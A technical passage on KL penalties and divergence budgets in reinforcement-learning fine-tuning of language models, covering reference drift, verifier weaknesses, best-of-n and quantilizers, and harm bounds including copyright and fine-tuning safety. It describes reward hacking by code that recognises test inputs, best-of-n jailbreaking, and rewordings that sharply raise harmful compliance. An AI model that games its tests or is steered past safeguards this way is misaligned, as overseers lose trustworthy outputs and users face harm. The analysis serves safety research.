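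As with Zhou's controller, total drift can keep growing when the reference moves. Zhang and Ba's equations show why if we follow a single direction in the model's weights. Let g be a steady push from the reward, α the learning rate, and δ the distance between the policy's weights and the reference's. For small distances, the KL is about ½λδ², where λ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. Each update gives

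new δ = (η − αβλ)·δ + αg

If training is stable, δ settles at αg/(1 − η + αβλ). The logged KL then stays constant, but the policy's weights keep moving by (1 − η)·δ per update and the reference follows at the same speed. With a fixed reference, η is 1, so the movement stops once the penalty balances the push g.

At η = 0.99, with the average updated every step, the policy moves one hundredth of δ per update. After 1,000 updates, it is about 10δ from where it started, and its divergence from the original model is roughly 100 times the logged value. After 2,000 updates, the divergence is roughly 400 times the logged value. In a real run, the drift usually slows as the model improves, but this is because little reward is left to gain, not because the penalty stops it.

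Periodically resetting the reference model has the same effect. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stages of 400 steps between resets. If the policy moved equally far in the same direction during each stage, its final divergence from the original model would be 26², or 676, times the divergence within one stage. By the β/i rule for repeated resets, 26 fully converged stages at β = 0.001 would correspond to a single run at β of about 0.00004.

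### Whether the verifier is right

Together, the reasons developers give for dropping the penalty imply that it lowers reward without preventing any harm. By this reasoning, the verifier is correct, so the policy can't overoptimize it, and drift from the reference is harmless because it leads only to better answers.

Lambert's more careful claim, mentioned earlier, is that verifiable rewards are only "much less prone" to overoptimization. DeepSeek's experience with R1 fits this. Late in training, the team added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that training longer on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. Because these rewards were less reliable, they used them only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, and they describe no increase in β. The argument for β = 0 doesn't cover those steps, because a verifier supplied only part of the reward.

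Verifiers also check less than developers care about. R1's mathematics rule checks only the final answer, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right number earns full reward. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. The science questions are multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess is right 12.5% to 25% of the time.

*DeepSeekMath* notes that no one can ensure a reliable reward signal in very complex tasks, and that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of solution steps, are wrong. *Euston* (2026) trains a model against mathematical sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claims). It uses no judge model during training, so the policy can't earn reward by flattering one, though there may be other ways to game the reward.

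In coding tasks, for instance, a program can pass the tests by recognizing their inputs and returning stored answers. Dymetman shows that, as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference restricted to responses that pass, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference solves a hard problem properly in 1 response out of 1,000 and games the tests in 1 out of 10,000, then 1 in 11 of the filtered model's responses would be gamed, an increase from 0.01% to about 9%.

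With β = 0, all passing responses earn the same reward, so a policy that passes by always gaming the tests scores as well as one that passes without gaming them. A very small penalty would, at best, keep the share of passing responses that game the tests at its level before training. If gamed solutions were ten times as common as proper ones at that point, the share would be 91%. A developer who distrusts the verifier therefore gains little from a β of 0.001, and would do better to improve the tests or inspect the solutions that pass.

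### Whether drift is harmless

Even a perfect verifier doesn't constrain the parts of a model's output that it doesn't check. R1-Zero was rewarded for correctness and format, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) and regular resets of the reference model, so a penalty of that kind was not enough to prevent these problems.

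Training can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. The model in *Rewarding the Unlikely* writes proofs for Lean, a highly reliable verifier that checks every step against formal rules. With β at 0.02, the trained model solved more problems than the starting model when both had only a few attempts per problem, but fewer when both had many. Similarly, training in *DeepSeekMath* with β at 0.04 improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several answers, but did not raise the chance that at least one was correct.

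A weaker penalty may make this narrowing worse. A real network usually can't represent the filtered model exactly, so training has to settle for an imperfect policy. Dymetman compares two such policies in a toy example with five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers in the same proportions as the reference. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of the probability. The varied policy scores higher on the penalized objective only when β is above about 0.064.

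Drift can also make a model lose older skills. *RL's Razor*, the study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal mentioned earlier, found that when a model learns a new task, how much it forgets of earlier ones correlates closely with how far it has diverged from the starting version (R² = 0.96). This is evidence that drift is not harmless, but the harm it shows is a loss of ability. The study's measure of forgetting would not detect a model that stayed just as capable but became more willing to help with something dangerous.

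### How far training drifts without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues also give a reason to worry less about setting β = 0. Among policies that perform equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the original model, even without a KL penalty. In experiments, they traced this to the model learning from its own samples. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do, but this had no discernible effect on how close the model stayed to the original.

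The filtered model helps explain the result because, as Dymetman proves, it has the smallest KL from the reference of all policies that are always correct. A model that learned by keeping its own correct answers in their original proportions would become this filtered model. Its KL from the reference is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference answers correctly. This is only 4.6 nats for a problem the reference solves once in a hundred attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from other sources can instead pull the model toward text it would almost never have written.

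Lambert gives a related example from Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained models to navigate from images using directions such as north and east, then tested them using left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

A model can therefore stay fairly close to its starting point when β = 0. In one run Lambert shows, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained for about a million episodes with no penalty. The KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed, a pattern he calls healthy. But a tendency toward low divergence doesn't cap the divergence, and Shenfeld's comparison is with supervised fine-tuning at equal performance. The tendency also comes from learning on the model's own samples, so it may be weaker in agent training, where some of the text comes from older versions of the model.

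### Whether the penalty only costs reward

GLM-5 and TMax support the claim that the penalty costs reward. TMax also shows that it can buy something, since a small penalty reduced the severity of collapses. Zhang and Ba go further and report that a small positive β was necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. (Many smaller experiments use LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.)

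The penalty doesn't always make training easier, though. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes training a small Llama model at β = 0 and β = 0.04. The paper reports using one-fifth the learning rate with the penalty because higher rates made training highly unstable. One possible cause is GRPO's KL estimator, whose gradient can become very large when a token's probability falls far below its reference value.

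Developers can also remove other restraints and keep the KL penalty. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed clipping from GRPO but kept the penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 38.3%. They trained with LoRA on only 1,800 school mathematics problems. The result suggests that clipping is unnecessary at this scale, but they did not test removing the penalty in any of the variants they built from GRPO.

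These comparisons measure reward, accuracy and stability, so they would not show whether a penalty also prevented some harmful change in behaviour. They therefore can't establish that the penalty *only* lowers reward. *Euston* at least acknowledges that a β of 0.001 gives the policy substantial freedom, and treats its test of general ability as essential for that reason. By the same reasoning, a developer who sets β close to zero would also need to test for harmful behaviour outside the training tasks. DeepSeek evaluated R1's safety and judged it moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, but presents this as an assessment of the finished model and not as a basis for choosing β.

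## Measuring optimization strength in nats or bits

Several proposals express optimization strength in nats or bits. A common unit would let a developer state one budget for every method, whether or not it has a β or a verifier. But the proposals measure different things, and two policies with the same figure can behave very differently. A PPO run that ends 10 nats from its reference has not necessarily optimized harder than best-of-n sampling that ends 6 nats away.

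### Bits for hitting a small target

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure for any process that steers toward some outcomes over others. It uses the probability that, without any optimization, the result would have been at least as good as the one achieved. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

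For a language model, responses are ranked by proxy reward, and their probabilities come from the reference policy. In the three-response example, response C counts as 6.6 bits of optimization because the reference policy does that well only 1% of the time. Response B counts as 3.3 bits, and A, the worst response, counts as zero.

These bits measure the size of the target a process hits. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores how many attempts a process needs and how hard the search is, and Yudkowsky replied that he was not measuring the work of finding the target. The bits also don't measure the stakes. In one of his examples, a switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position takes one bit.

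The measure also uses only the ranking, so a response that barely beats the next one scores the same as one that is far better. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines two ways to account for the size of the improvement, and neither works well. One uses the share of expected utility, counted from the worst possible outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Adding a terrible outcome with zero probability then drives the measure toward zero. The other, which the review credits to John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities with an exponential formula. Doubling every utility then doubles the bits, so the bits are meaningless without the utility's scale, just as β is meaningless without the reward's scale.

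Another difficulty is deciding what would have happened without optimization. One commenter on the review notes that getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and argues that choosing the default distribution is most of the problem. Language-model fine-tuning largely avoids this problem because the reference policy serves as the default, but the measured optimization strength still depends on which model the developer chooses as the reference.

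### Quantilizers and best-of-n

A quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of the reference policy's responses, ranked by the proxy reward. Responses in that fraction become 1/q times as likely, and all others get probability zero. Every response the quantilizer can produce therefore has the same log density ratio, ln(1/q), so its KL divergence from the reference policy is also ln(1/q). This is 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) for keeping the top 10% and 4.6 nats (6.6 bits) for keeping the top 1%.

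A developer can get the same effect by drawing from the reference until a response reaches a chosen reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) analyze this method, rewind-and-repeat, in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If a single draw passes with probability w, the divergence is ln(1/w) and the method needs 1/w draws on average. They show that the number of draws gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence. If draw M is the first to pass, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero when M is 1. A response accepted on the tenth draw gives an estimate of 2.83 nats.

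Best-of-n favours high-ranking responses more gradually. To find its divergence, give each response its percentile u under the reference, so that u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The reference's density is 1, so this is also the density ratio. Its average logarithm is ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u], and E[ln u] works out to −1/n. The result is

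KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table also gives the highest possible win rate of the selected response against a single draw from the reference, as judged by the reward used for selection. Beirami and colleagues prove that this maximum is n/(n + 1).

| n | KL in nats | KL in bits | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 99.9% |
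| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 99.998% |

Going from 64 to 60,000 draws more than triples the divergence but raises the win rate by only 1.5 percentage points. The reward may still rise a lot, because the win rate doesn't measure how large each win is.

Rewind-and-repeat with a threshold at the top 0.1% also needs 1,000 draws on average. Its win rate is 99.95%, slightly higher than that of best-of-1,000, but its divergence is 6.9 nats, 1 nat more. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n gives more reward for a given divergence, while rewind-and-repeat gives more for a given amount of computation.

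### When the best-of-n formula is exact

The derivation of the best-of-n formula assumes that percentiles vary continuously, though many papers treat the formula as exact. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that it is exact when there are infinitely many possible responses, each has a different reward, and the rewards vary continuously. A real model has a finite set of responses, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound in that case.

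The bound is tight when the n draws are unlikely to include repeats. If no response has a probability above δ, the bound is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. With n = 1,000 and no response more likely than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. Long, open-ended responses are often at least that rare.

A short answer can be far more probable than a long one. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. Best-of-n can at most double the better output's probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives 3.17 nats at n = 64. The same limit applies when answers are rewarded only as right or wrong and the reference model is right half the time, no matter how varied its correct answers are.

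In another example, the best of five responses has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. As n grows, the divergence levels off near 1.4 nats, then climbs again once n is large enough for the rare response to appear among the samples. Measurements with Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, show a similar gap between the formula and the actual divergence on real prompts. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula's estimate was already too high at n of about 20.

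The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n can overstate the true value. A proposed estimator corrects for this by using the reference model's probability for the selected response, and it closely followed the true divergence in the examples tested. Earlier comparisons based on the formula were conservative, because best-of-n had used no more KL than they reported.

### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

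The fitted gold-reward curves described earlier use √KL because Bai and colleagues had found that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with √KL for much of training. They explained this by considering small changes to the policy. KL is zero at the reference and can't be negative, so it grows with the square of a small change. The reward grows in proportion to the change, because nobody had optimized the starting policy for that reward. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL.

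The optimal policy from the first section makes this concrete. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward over the reference's responses. When β is large, the optimum gains about σ²/β in reward and moves about σ²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives

gain ≈ σ·√(2·KL)

Half a nat brings a gain of one standard deviation, and 2 nats bring two. Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

Bai and colleagues guessed that the line relating reward to √KL might be an upper bound on the reward. Mroueh proves a version of this for rewards whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that case, no policy can raise the average reward above the reference's by more than σ·√(2·KL), whatever algorithm produces it. Heavier tails permit larger gains. The bound applies to the reward used in training. When that reward is a proxy,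 Mroueh shows that its errors reduce the gain in gold reward.

Best-of-n comes close to this ceiling. With normally distributed rewards, the best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the ceiling at 5.91 nats is 3.44.

The straight line led Bai and colleagues to suggest that most of RLHF training makes only small changes to the policy. The line is weak evidence for this, because a normally distributed reward gives the same line whether the changes are small or large. Their runs typically stayed below 100 nats, but even 50 nats corresponds to responses becoming about 5 × 10²¹ times more likely. Over a 500-token response, though, 50 nats averages only 0.1 nats per token, so the change to each token may still be small.

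They also conjecture that the relation has practical uses. Policies of different sizes trained with the same reward model had roughly parallel lines, so a developer might be able to predict a large model's reward from a small one's. A departure from the line might also show when training stops concentrating the model on behaviour it already has and starts teaching it something new.

### Where the unit fails

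In theory, best-of-n and KL-constrained reinforcement learning should use KL in much the same way. Yang et al. proved that, for a model whose tokens are independent, the two policies converge as responses get longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend this result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They assume the reward is a sum of local rewards along the text.

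The result shows only that the per-token divergence between the two policies approaches zero, so the total divergence could still grow. It also requires n, the number of draws, to rise exponentially with response length. At 0.25 nats per token, a 24-token response needs e⁶, or about 400, draws. At 0.15 nats per token, a 1,000-token response needs e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Without a penalty, the divergence in their PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from the policy left by the previous one. Best-of-n always samples near the reference, and its divergence grows only with ln n. They calculated the best-of-n divergence with the usual formula, which can only overstate it, so correcting any error would widen the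 gap.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike, though not identical, when compared by proxy reward instead of KL. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but its gold reward later peaked higher.

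Gao and colleagues give two reasons why KL can mislead. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and a very small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. If a model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training makes it open all of them that way without changing anything else, the KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If training also raises the model's rate of compliance with a certain dangerous request from 1% to 100%, the KL on that prompt is 4.6 nats too.

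Beirami and colleagues point out that an attacker who supplies the reward can use best-of-n to jailbreak a model. At n = 1,000, this attack moves the model at most 5.9 nats from its original distribution. They also suggest that risk-management teams could preserve safety by guaranteeing that a deployed policy stays near a safe reference, but they don't say how near. A limit in nats can't guarantee safety by itself, because the harm also depends on what the reward favors.

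Budgets are also harder to compare when response lengths differ. A budget of 0.15 nats per token allows 150 nats over 1,000 tokens, more than a budget of 6 nats over 24 tokens, even though the second allows more per token (0.25 nats). The policy can distribute the 150 nats unevenly across tokens. Turning a 1% chance of compliance into a certainty takes 4.6 nats at either length, so a per-token budget leaves more room for such a change as responses get longer.

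Averaging over prompts can hide the change altogether, as the first section explained. Best-of-n has a milder version of this problem, because the same n produces less divergence on a question with one obvious answer than on an open-ended one.

### What a budget could limit

Part of the confusion arises because three different quantities are measured in nats. KL is the average log density ratio over the policy's responses. The maximum log density ratio describes the response whose probability has grown by the largest factor. Yudkowsky's measure describes how highly an outcome ranks, and it can be averaged over the policy's responses.

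The table compares three policies for the three-response example. Each has a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats from the reference. The first three numeric columns are in nats.

| Policy | KL | Maximum log density ratio | Average rank | Share of responses that are C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.53 | 10% |
| Best of 36 | 2.31 | 3.41 | 2.95 | 30% |
| Penalized optimum, β = 0.55 | 2.30 | 4.12 | 3.18 | 62% |

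If C is harmful, the penalized optimum produces six times as much harm as the quantilizer at the same KL. The maximum log density ratio reflects this difference, because no response's probability grows by a larger factor than C's in any of these policies.

Limiting rank would not limit drift from the reference. If a policy always gives the same median-reward response, and the reference would produce that response once in 10²⁰ attempts, the policy's rank is only 1 bit but its divergence from the reference is 46 nats. Rank also isn't zero without optimization, since the reference's own responses average 1 nat (1.44 bits) when rewards vary continuously.

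A developer who wants to limit how much likelier any harmful response can become would want to cap the maximum log density ratio. If that maximum is M, no response or group of responses can become more than e^M times as likely. Limits on harm can build on this property, as the next section explains. A quantilizer has a maximum of ln(1/q) by construction. Best-of-n has a maximum of at most ln n, because the chosen response must be one of n draws.

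A KL budget doesn't usefully cap how much likelier a single response can become. Raising one response's probability from 10⁻¹² to 1%, while keeping the others in proportion, makes it ten billion times likelier. This is a log density ratio of 23 nats, but the KL divergence is only 0.22 nats.

Some measures fall between the average and the maximum. Aminian and colleagues use coverage, which averages the density ratio instead of its logarithm and so gives more weight to large increases. For the best of 1,000 continuous draws, coverage is about 500, between the exponential of the KL (about 370) and the maximum ratio (1,000). Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter α. It approaches KL as α tends to 1 and the maximum log density ratio as α tends to infinity.

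The maximum increase in log-probability is hard to measure after reinforcement learning, because finding it would mean checking every possible response. A sample can easily miss a rare response whose probability has grown greatly. Best-of-n guarantees an upper limit without any search, but a limit of 10 nats allows about 22,000 draws per answer, and each draw takes compute. A developer can instead estimate KL from samples at every checkpoint.

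KL is also a reasonable measure for comparing policies produced by the same method. For best-of-n with continuous rewards, all three quantities rise with n, so any of them would put two best-of-n policies in the same order. At n = 1,000, the KL is 5.9 nats, the maximum is 6.9 and the average rank is 7.5. At n = 60,000, they are 10.0, 11.0 and 11.6.

PPO has no such formula, but Gao and colleagues found clear trends against KL within each method, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for two policy sizes. A developer who has measured a peak at 28 nats for PPO with a particular reward model and typical response length can reasonably start from 28 nats in the next run of the same kind.

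## Deriving a divergence limit from a tolerated risk

A divergence budget set where the gold reward peaks protects average quality. To limit harm, a developer can decide how often a harmful response is acceptable and calculate how far the policy may move without exceeding that rate. The calculation has to hold for any reward, because a flawed one might favour harmful responses above all others.

### Capping how much likelier a response can become

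Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers in 2016, proved a bound of this kind for them. It relies on the fact that sampling from the best fraction q of responses makes none of them more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(y) be the harm done by response y, which is never negative. Then

Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ π_ref(y)·c(y)

The policy's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's. If c(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, expected harm is the probability of a harmful response.

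Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in a million times, and the developer will tolerate one in a thousand. The probability can then rise by a factor of at most 1,000, so 1/q can be at most 1,000 and q must be at least 0.001. The corresponding budget is a maximum log density ratio of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

The developer doesn't need to know which responses are harmful or how the reward scores them, because the bound covers the worst case, in which every harmful response ranks in the top 0.1%. If harmful responses are spread evenly through the ranking, their rate stays at one in a million.

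A looser cap would not give the same guarantee. If training made one response 2,000 times likelier and that were the only harmful response, the harm rate would rise to one in 500. The quantilizer also has the highest average proxy reward possible within the cap, because it makes the best responses 1,000 times likelier until their probabilities sum to one. If rewards are normally distributed, its average reward is 3.4 standard deviations above the reference's mean.

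### What a KL budget guarantees

Reinforcement learning usually controls the average log density ratio instead of the maximum. To see what that guarantees, sort all responses into harmful and harmless ones. Let p₀ be the reference's probability of a harmful response and p the policy's. Within each group, the policy's average log density ratio is at least the logarithm of how much the group as a whole has grown. Adding up the two groups gives

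p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality: merging outcomes into groups can't increase the divergence between two distributions. If the KL stays within a budget, the left side must too, which limits p. A policy reaches the limit if it multiplies every harmful response's probability by the same factor and shrinks all the others by a common factor. A tighter limit would therefore require some knowledge of the reward.

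Ziegler's team used 6 nats as one of its divergence targets. If the base rate of harm is one in a million, a budget of that size permits a harm probability of up to about 0.48. Keeping the probability at or below one in a thousand requires a budget of about 0.0059 nats, roughly a thousand times smaller. When the tolerated rate p is small and well above the base rate p₀, the required budget is close to p·(ln(p/p₀) − 1).

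Many papers instead use Pinsker's inequality because it is simpler. It bounds the change in harm probability by √(KL/2). The table compares the divergence limits, in nats, that each approach requires.

| Base rate | Tolerated rate | Maximum log density ratio | KL, by data processing | KL, by Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0059 | 0.000002 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 0.082 | 0.0002 |
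| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 20.7 | 0.020 | 0.000002 |

In the first row, Pinsker's inequality gives a budget about 3,000 times smaller than necessary. Its bound does not depend on the base rate, so it must hold even for a reference model that is harmful half the time, where a tiny divergence is enough to move the rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Above 2 nats, the bound places no limit on the change.

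A much safer reference model allows only a modestly larger KL budget. Lowering its rate of harmful responses from one in a million to one in a trillion triples the budget, while the cap on the density ratio becomes a million times looser. KL weights a harmful response by how often the policy gives it, so the tolerated rate largely determines the budget.

A budget of 0.0059 nats allows the reward to rise by only about 0.11 standard deviations, according to the small-change formula in the previous section. The quantilizer could raise it by 3.4 under the same guarantee. With rewards normalized to a variance of 1, staying within the budget would require a β of about 9, roughly 90 times the larger of Ziegler's fixed coefficients.

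Knowing the reward allows a slightly larger budget. In the three-response example, a budget of 0.06 nats kept the harmful response C to 5%, because part of the optimal policy's divergence went to response B. A developer who didn't know the rewards would have to assume that all of it could go to C, and would have to lower the budget to 0.041 nats.

### What the guarantee depends on

These calculations start from a known base rate, which is hard to establish for rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million responses with no harmful ones among them, and a judge that reliably recognizes harm. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, had three AI judges label the same set of responses, and the judges marked about 23%, 16% and 11% of them as unsafe.

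The base rate also depends on how people phrase their requests, so measuring it on only one wording can be badly misleading. In the same study, a small instruction-tuned model complied with 13% of a benchmark's harmful requests in their original wording and with 92% in the most effective of 20 rewordings.

The KL budget is far more restrictive than the cap on the log density ratio, but it is less sensitive to an error in the base rate. If the true rate is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the 6.9-nat cap allows a harm probability of 10%, while the 0.0059-nat KL budget allows only 0.26%.

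The bound applies to the true KL, not to an estimate of it. Suppose training has raised the harm rate from one in a million to one in a thousand and changed nothing else. A batch of 1,000 responses would have a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the k1 estimate would be −0.001 nats. Estimating the KL to within about 10% would take more than 100,000 responses. More than 100 of those would be harmful, so a developer who could recognize them could estimate the harm rate directly by counting them.

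The sampling method can also bias the estimate. In one of their training runs, Latif and colleagues sampled responses from sharpened probabilities and excluded the least likely tokens, as is common, but computed the KL penalty from the model's unmodified probabilities. They point out that the logged value is therefore not an unbiased estimate of the true divergence. It would not reflect a rise in the probability of tokens that the sampler always excludes.

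The tolerated rate must also account for how harm accumulates across responses and actions. At one harmful response in a thousand, a user who receives 1,000 independent responses has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. For an agent, limits on individual actions multiply over a sequence. If each of ten actions can become up to ten times more likely, the whole sequence can become up to ten billion times more likely. The limit would have to cover the whole sequence, and the definition of harm would have to include damage caused by several actions that are harmless individually.

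A KL budget limits how often harm occurs, not how severe it is, so it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed and a few outcomes matter far more than the rest. A reference model that imperfectly imitates trusted behaviour can also have a higher base rate of harm than the behaviour it copies. The next section covers both problems.

### A limit under one prompt format

The KL and the harm probability must refer to the same prompts. If a developer measures both as averages over one set of prompts, the bound holds for the averages. Even changing the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a user's request, takes a prompt outside that set.

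An experiment by Latif and colleagues makes the gap easy to see. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse anything dangerous. They removed the prompt for testing, because people who download an open model can't be relied on to include it.

One version used GRPO with a β of 0.04, the same value as *DeepSeekMath*. The code computed the penalty with the safety instruction in place for both the policy and the reference. With that instruction, both models might refuse nearly every harmful request and have almost no divergence, but they could still behave very differently without it.

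Latif and colleagues conclude that the small divergences logged in training do not bound the change in the plain-chat unsafe rate. Their argument uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the change in the unsafe rate by √(KL/2) for a fixed distribution of prompts and system instructions. Applying the bound to plain chat would require a limit on the KL in plain chat, which the training penalty doesn't supply.

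The logged values would have given only a weak guarantee even with the instruction in place. They stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, and responses averaged about 745 tokens, which allows up to about 1.4 nats per response. By Pinsker's inequality, the unsafe rate could then change by up to 84 percentage points.

No such change occurred. The unsafe rate in plain chat was 15.4% before GRPO training and 15.2% after it, based on eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts, and the difference is well within chance. The experiment exposes a gap in the guarantee without showing that the penalty failed. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93% to 88%, largely because the model left more answers unfinished. That drop could be due to chance (p = 0.052), but the penalty didn't cover those prompts either.

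A developer could close part of the gap by measuring both KL and the base rate in every format in which people will use the model. When Latif and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3, an open model family, the share of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% at one model size, with no change to the weights.

### Budgets for copyright

In 2023, Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed near access-freeness, a copyright criterion under which a model should behave almost as if it had never had access to a protected work. It requires the model's divergence from a "safe" model trained without that work to stay within a budget K for every prompt.

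This approach suits copying better than most other harms. A model that has never seen a novel is extremely unlikely to write a long passage from it word for word, so the base rate is tiny, and it can be calculated from the safe model's probabilities. A model that copies the passage must also diverge far from the safe model on it.

The calculation above can determine K, which the criterion leaves open. Suppose the safe model gives the tokens of a 50-token passage an average log-probability of −2 nats, so that it would write the whole passage with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. If the developer tolerates one reproduction in a million attempts, the limit on the maximum log density ratio can be as high as 86 nats. A KL budget would have to be about 0.00009 nats to guarantee the same rate. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy could reproduce the passage in about 20% of its responses, and with 100 nats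 it could do so every time.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) turns the criterion into a method for generating text. It combines a small safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with a larger "risky" model that may have memorized copyrighted books. Before each token, the method computes the distribution closest to the risky model whose KL from the safe model is within a set limit. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities.

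If the user allows k nats per token and responses have at most T tokens, the total budget is K = k·T. Tokens on which the models agree use little of it, and the method carries the unused part forward to later tokens. It also starts with a smaller budget when the prompt looks memorized, judging by the five prompt tokens whose probability is highest under the risky model relative to the safe one.

This method satisfies two of the premises that a training penalty usually doesn't. It computes each token's KL over the whole vocabulary, without sampling error, and it enforces the limit on every prompt in use. However, it requires running two models side by side, which slowed generation by about 10% in the main test.

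He and colleagues tried eleven values of k between 0.1 and 20 nats per token in their experiments, rather than deriving the budgets from a tolerated probability of copying. Responses were up to 200 tokens long, so K ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats. For the illustrative passage above, even the smallest K would permit a 20% chance of reproduction.

He and colleagues judged the settings by measuring how much the models copied from 16 copyrighted novels. They combined six measures of overlap into a score on which the risky model is 0% and the safe model is 100%. They called a setting highly protective if it scored at least 75%, and reported the best quality among those settings. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model, the method reached 53% factual accuracy while meeting the threshold, compared with 9% for the safe model alone.

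The team used a safety measurement to select these budgets. But they chose the 75% threshold as a round number to mark a substantial reduction, and it does not correspond to any stated level of legal or financial risk. He and colleagues also caution that meeting the criterion does not certify that a model avoids infringement, and that the criterion's meaning depends on the safe model being free of protected text.

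Their other experiments show that K alone doesn't determine how much a model copies. Letting the model use its whole budget as early as needed gave a worse trade-off between copying and quality than releasing the budget gradually, though both rules aim at the same total. Copying tends to begin near the start of a response, so allowing divergence early is the most dangerous. The team also tested a version that caps the maximum log density ratio, as a quantilizer does. Its output was more fluent for the same reduction in copying, but less accurate.

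### A harm bound for fine-tuning

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) comes closer to the harms that usually concern AI safety researchers. It addresses the risk that customers who fine-tune a company's model on their own data can undo its safety training. A guardrail model, which is a classifier that flags unsafe text, scores each training response every few tokens. The model learns to imitate text that looks safe, while a KL penalty with weight λ holds it close to the original model where the text looks unsafe.

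In tests where all the customer data was harmful, ordinary fine-tuning cut a small Llama model's share of safe responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 90% to 3%. The new method kept it at 89%.

The paper also proves a bound on harm:

harm after ≤ harm before + √(2ε) + δ

Here ε is the average KL between the fine-tuned and original models over whole responses, and δ is the guardrail's worst-case rate of missing harmful text. The KL term comes from Pinsker's inequality but is twice as large as necessary, which the paper acknowledges and accepts for tidiness. With this looser term, the bound gives no guarantee once the divergence reaches 0.5 nats per response.

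The guardrail term δ only loosens the guarantee, because a step in the proof already shows that total harm rises by at most √(2ε), whatever the guardrail does. A better guardrail may well make the method safer, but the theorem doesn't show this.

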